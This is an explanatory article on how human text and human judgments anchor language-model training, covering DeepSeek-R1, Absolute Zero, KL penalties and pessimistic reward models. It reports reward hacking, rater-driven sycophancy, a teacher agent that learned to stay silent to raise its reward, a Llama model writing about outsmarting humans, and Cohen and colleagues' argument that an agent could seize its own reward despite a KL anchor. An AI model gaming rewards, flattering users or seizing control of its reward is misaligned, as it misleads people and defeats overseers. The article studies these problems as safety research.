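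Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This combines tallying with take-the-best, the shortcuts from the study of city sizes.

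The suggested rule predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two shortcuts, which matched Centaur's accuracy and was simple enough to understand. A shopping assistant that copied these people would reproduce their shortcuts too, but one that used the rule to understand them could infer that they want a good product and weigh the experts' ratings more carefully for them.

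## Language models: human text as the starting point and the anchor

Before Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, it had already learned a lot about people by predicting their writing. All large language models start this way, in a stage called pretraining. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This is behavioural cloning with words in place of chess moves. The trained model can then write by repeatedly choosing a token from its predictions.

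Developers usually continue training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Human text gives the model its starting point, and it can also act as an anchor that limits how far the rewards change the model.

### A clone of many writers

Maia learned chess from players of similar strength, and spiced self-play learned driving habits from an expert. A language model learns from text written by experts, beginners, comedians, liars and even other models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model from the company DeepSeek that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

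An ideal predictor of such a mixture would work out who is probably writing. If hᵢ is the policy of writer type i, its prediction would be

τ(next token | text) = Σ w(i | text) hᵢ(next token | text),

where w(i | text) is the probability that a writer of type i produced the text so far. Suppose half of all writers are careful and get a certain sum right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and get it right 30% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The model gives the right answer a probability of 60%. If the text already contains a slip that careless writers make three times as often, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 75%, and the right answer falls to 45%.

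A language model can predict a wrong answer to a sum it is able to do, because some writers would get that sum wrong. Reinforcement learning can improve such a model without teaching it any arithmetic, by favouring what careful writers do. A model trained to imitate a single expert gives reinforcement learning far fewer behaviours to select from.

### Reward minus a penalty

For tasks with no clear right answer, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, give the standard objective as

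E[R] − β KL(π‖τ),

where R is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and τ is the model as it was before this stage. The weight β does the same job as λ in chess, and the best policy is again the anchor's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), as in Bayes' rule.

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If the original model would write a certain answer once in 1,000 tries, a model that always gives that answer has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, so the answer must score at least that much more than the original model's usual answers to make up for it.

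The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It learned from answers that people had compared, and it may give high scores to strange text that no one would like. Exploiting such errors during training is called reward hacking.

### Reasoning without human demonstrations

Maths problems have answers that a program can check, so they need no reward model. Developers had still usually begun by training models on written examples of good reasoning. Guo and colleagues suspected that these examples held models back, because people often leave out steps such as checking their work. They skipped that stage and trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero as follows:

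1. The model receives a question in maths, coding, science or logic and writes 16 answers.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It also rewards the model for clearly separating its reasoning from its answer.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
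4. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, for example, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58 (ignoring the reward for format). The reward does not depend on how the model reasons.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both results were far above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

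Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model trained on human data. Its pretraining text included a great deal of maths and code, and Guo and colleagues say that this allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. A network with random settings would almost never solve a competition problem. With all 16 answers wrong, none would be better than average, and the model would learn nothing. The training questions also came largely from human exams and competitions.

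### What readability cost

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* traces the mixing to its training on text in both languages. The reward did not depend on language, so nothing in it encouraged the model to stick to one. Self-play agents in Diplomacy lost human habits for a similar reason.

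To build a more readable model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put some human priors back. They collected correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers trained the base model on a few thousand of these examples, then returned to reinforcement learning, adding a reward that increased with the share of words in the right language. Two further rounds of training covered general tasks such as writing.

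| Test | R1-Zero | After the rewritten examples | After more reasoning practice | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| Competition coding (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| American maths competition (AIME) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
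| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The rewritten examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Further training recovered the lost AIME points, but the finished model still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and in science. The reward for using one language also lowered performance slightly, which the researchers accepted because people prefer readable text.

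*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the DeepSeek team as seeing "better performance" than R1-Zero's when they used starting data designed with human priors. The finished model did score better on most of these tests, but it also had further training of other kinds. The scores from just after training on the rewritten examples are a better guide to the effect of those examples alone, and they are mixed.

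The rewriting also made the model seem more like a person. R1 often writes "I" when it reasons, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. Guo and colleagues say users find the first-person style more engaging but warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much.

### Problems that the model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and removed the human-written questions. They present their system as a step towards the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton foresee. One language model invents programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one from the other two. When the program is missing, the model gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

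The model earns a reward for inventing problems of a useful difficulty. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The researchers gave the model just one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

They compared their method with others that trained versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on human-selected problems. The scores below are averages over coding and maths tests.

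| Method | Starting version | Human-selected problems | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Coder | 22,000 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 39.8 | 48.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' results show that self-made problems can replace much of the human-selected material, but not that self-made problems are better. Their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, a result they emphasize, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. Among models that started from the general version, the one trained on 57,000 human-selected problems did better than Absolute Zero.

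The method also depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining. The score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. It rose by only 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much weaker. The coding version of Qwen was worse at maths than the general version before this training and slightly better after it. "Zero" refers to the data added at this stage, since all these models had already learned from human text and code.

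The Llama model also once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence of danger. But the reward checked only a response's form and whether its answer was right, so nothing in training discouraged such text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### An anchor that moves

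Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty to stay close to a predictive model. In DeepSeek's 2025 recipe, Guo and colleagues keep the penalty but make it very weak (β = 0.001), and they replace the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. They explain that a model may have to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the anchor balances freedom to explore with stable training.

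A simplified calculation shows how much a moving anchor loosens the constraint. Suppose that training reaches the best policy for each anchor before the researchers replace it. The first stage gives π₁ ∝ τ exp(R/β). With π₁ as the new anchor, the second stage gives π₂ ∝ τ exp(2R/β), and after n stages

πₙ ∝ τ exp(nR/β).

This is the same as a single stage with a weight of β/n. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, so the original human text could end up with as little as 1/26 of the influence that β alone would give it. Real training does not reach the best policy at each stage, so this is only a rough guide. The human text still stays in the formula because τ multiplies everything, so an answer that the original model could never write remains impossible.

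DeepSeek also changed where the penalty applies. An older method, PPO, subtracts it from the reward at every token. Guo and colleagues point out that this may discourage long answers, which reasoning models need. Their algorithm, GRPO, adds the penalty to the training objective, separately from the reward.

A weak anchor is less risky when a program can check the answers. For general requests, DeepSeek relied on reward models, but found that training on their scores for too long led to reward hacking. It therefore used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Keeping this training short helped limit reward hacking, as a strong anchor might have done.

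Few leading developers publish these settings, so DeepSeek's recipe may not be typical. But other developers also have reason to weaken the KL penalty. Beigi and colleagues note that such penalties restrict what a model can learn and often make it perform worse.

### When the anchor is only a guess about people

Cohen and colleagues argue that even a strong anchor to human behaviour may not stop a model from doing something terrible that people would never do, because the anchor is only a prediction of what people would do.

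Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain harmful action. An imitator cannot be sure of that, so it gives the action a probability of 1%. Write h for the person's policy and τ for the imitator's, and suppose an agent's policy π is identical to τ. Then

KL(h‖τ) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01,

KL(π‖τ) = 0,

KL(π‖h) = ∞.

Training an imitator reduces the first quantity, and by that measure this imitator is nearly perfect. The agent incurs no penalty, yet it sometimes does things the person never would. Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen however small the first two quantities are.

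Reinforcement learning can raise the small probability of a harmful action. If that probability starts at 0.01 and the action earns a high reward, the agent can take it every time and incur a penalty of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

The researchers then proved a more general result about an ideal imitator. It considers every prediction rule that a computer could follow and gives more prior weight to rules with shorter programs, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight. The argument runs roughly as follows:

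1. Take any rule that predicts what people do. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, and after that predicts that people will act to maximize the agent's reward.
2. The variant needs Δ extra bits of program to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
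3. The event has never happened, so the two rules have always made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must give the reward-maximizing behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its total probability. An agent can adopt that behaviour for a KL cost of at most Δ log 2, however long it continues.

If Δ is 30 bits, the upper limit is about 21. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit.) Collecting more human data helps very little. Some simple events that had never happened will occur as the data grows, but the researchers proved that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows extraordinarily slowly.

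The theorem matters for safety only if earning nearly the maximum reward would be harmful, as it might be if an agent could seize control of its own reward. No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's anchor. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

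With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none of it, because Mixtral gives a high probability to a simple pattern continuing. With a budget of 10, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the budget-10 agent's in about 85% of comparisons and better than the budget-20 agent's in about 89%.

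With a divergence budget of 10, an agent can always do something that its anchor does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them. The agent chose silence no less often when the conversation was longer and the budget stayed the same, so a low divergence per token can be misleading.

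The experiment produced a bad teacher rather than a disaster. It did not test every part of the theory, and it did not show that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple. But it supports the main concern, that when an imitator is uncertain whether a person would act a certain way, an agent can learn to act that way regularly.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious anchor that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the anchor uses 0.6 and 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the system asks a human for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the anchor never overestimates the probability that the person would take an action, so a system that stays close to the anchor is guaranteed to stay close to the person's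 behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build such an anchor for a large language model, and a human would have to be available to help.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a different remedy in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), before Cohen and colleagues published their work. They argue that an anchor can prevent reward hacking if the penalty compares the situations an agent ends up in, as well as its actions, with those of the anchor.

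In one of their examples, a simulated system gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on saving money, so it learns to give slightly less insulin each time. No single dose differs much from normal treatment, but over time the patient's blood sugar goes far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions barely registers the change, but a penalty on situations registers it clearly.

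The researchers call the available reward a proxy for the true one, and assume that the two have a correlation of r in the situations that the original policy visits. Let μ be the distribution of situations and actions that the new policy produces, and let μ₀ be the original policy's. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = E[μ/μ₀ − 1],

where the average is over what the new policy does. They then proved that

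gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, and the guarantee no longer rules out harm.

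Chi-squared also penalizes behaviour that is rare under the original policy much more heavily than KL does. If the original policy does something 1% of the time and the new one always does it, KL is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the original does it one time in a million, KL is 13.8 and χ² is almost a million.

The table shows the true reward in five simulated tasks, with the best setting for each kind of penalty. Higher numbers are better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

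| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty was harmful in every task. Comparing situations helped most in the insulin and tomato tasks, where small changes in behaviour can add up.

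The evidence for chatbots is much weaker. A chatbot that gives a single answer does not affect later situations, so comparing situations is the same as comparing answers. Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore test only whether χ² worked better than KL, and the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs. The "true" reward was also just a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between comparing situations and comparing answers to matter more for AI agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

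This method would penalise the strategy in Cohen and colleagues' theorem much more heavily. If an imitator gives some behaviour a probability of 2^(−30), the penalty for that behaviour is about 21 under KL but about a billion under χ². However, the method would not correct the imitator's own mistakes. In the example of the harmful action, an agent that exactly copies the imitator has a χ² of zero but still does what the person never would.

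### A cautious reward in place of an anchor

The penalty compensates for a reward model that overrates strange answers, so a reward model that is more cautious in its scoring might make it unnecessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They repeatedly searched for answers the reward model scored highly. They then trained it to lower those scores as far as possible while still fitting people's recorded preferences, so that an answer keeps a high score only if the human data supports it.

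They tested the idea by training a small language model to summarize text. Another language model judged how often the small model's summaries were better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | Divergence with penalty | Divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

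Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to terrible summaries, while the pessimistic one led to good summaries very different from the original model's. Moving far from an anchor is therefore not harmful in itself. But the pessimistic model without a penalty barely beat the ordinary one with a penalty, by 40.8% to 40.2%. Its advantage was clearer in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 and the usual method scored 91.8.

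Xu and colleagues used a fixed set of preferences and a model with only about a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the method would work for leading systems. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the recorded preferences cover good answers well. The method still relies on a human prior, but it applies that prior through the reward instead of by keeping the model close to earlier text.

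### Bad habits from raters and writers

An anchor and a cautious reward both rely on human judgments as a guide to good behaviour, but those judgments can be wrong. Beigi and colleagues describe how reward models learn misleading shortcuts, such as treating long answers as more factual or agreement as a sign of helpfulness. The second shortcut leads to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are mistaken.

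A small bias in people's ratings can have a large effect on a model. Reward models commonly assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time (also an invented figure) when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model agreed with users half the time, a β of 1 would raise this to 60%, the same as the raters' preference. A β of 0.1 would raise it to 98%, turning the raters' mild preference for flattery into almost constant flattery by the model.

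Beigi and colleagues try to detect such shortcuts by turning the formula for the best policy around:

R = β log(π/τ) + a constant for each question.

The changes in a model's answers show what its training rewarded. Researchers trained a network to estimate this hidden reward by comparing answers from before and after training, then broke the estimate into parts that people could interpret. The estimated rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones. When the method flagged an answer as reward hacking, it was right more than 90% of the time. The researchers could then reduce the unwanted behaviour while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their earlier level. They tested the method on excessive length, needless refusals and an artificial reward, but not on sycophancy.

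Models can also pick up human biases directly from text, which Guo and colleagues give as one reason to avoid human examples of reasoning. The Centaur study offers indirect evidence of this. Even before its extra training, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as specialized models did, so it must have captured many human shortcuts and errors. But a model that can predict a bias may not show it when giving advice.

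Some biases in language models have no obvious human source. When Guo and colleagues used a model to judge pairs of answers, they asked it about each pair four times and shuffled the order of the answers, because such judges can be swayed by position. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

### A human bias that may help

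In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that one human bias is useful in training. They draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, which holds that people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. For example, someone with a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100 might act as if the chances were 50% and 30%.

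The researchers wanted to explain why models usually learn more from answers they write during training than from a fixed set of other models' answers. They suggested that a model's own answers are closer to what people would expect it to say. They also proved that clipping, a standard feature of PPO and GRPO, is a special case of a sampling method based on the human distortion. Clipping limits how much training responds once a token's probability has changed too far.

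They turned this idea into two changes that work with most training methods:

1. Every few steps, update the anchor to a recent version of the model.
2. For each token, limit the ratio between the model's probability and the anchor's to a range from about 0.22 to 4.48.

The more resource-intensive approach had won against a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as training on a fixed collection of answers. These changes closed that gap while still using a fixed collection. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, the win rate rose from about 15% to about 25%. One version trained more than six times as fast as the resource-intensive approach. In maths, a small model reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, while collecting new answers 64 times less often.

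These results show that the changes can make training cheaper, but give weaker evidence that human perception is the reason. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from updating the anchor, which might help simply because an old anchor becomes a poor comparison as the model improves. The best clipping limits were also symmetrical (4.48 is about 1/0.22), although the method allows uneven ones. The changes also helped in maths, where a correct answer doesn't depend on how anyone perceives probability. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the model still reasons in human language, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that prospect theory applies to text from language models.

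The changes also depended on good data. Answers to which the original model assigned very low probability led to worse results, and in maths, updating the anchor at every step made training collapse. Even so, Chicago Booth reports that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a related approach, with answers from a slightly older version of itself. A clearer test of the theory would compare the human distortion with equally strong distortions that people do not show.
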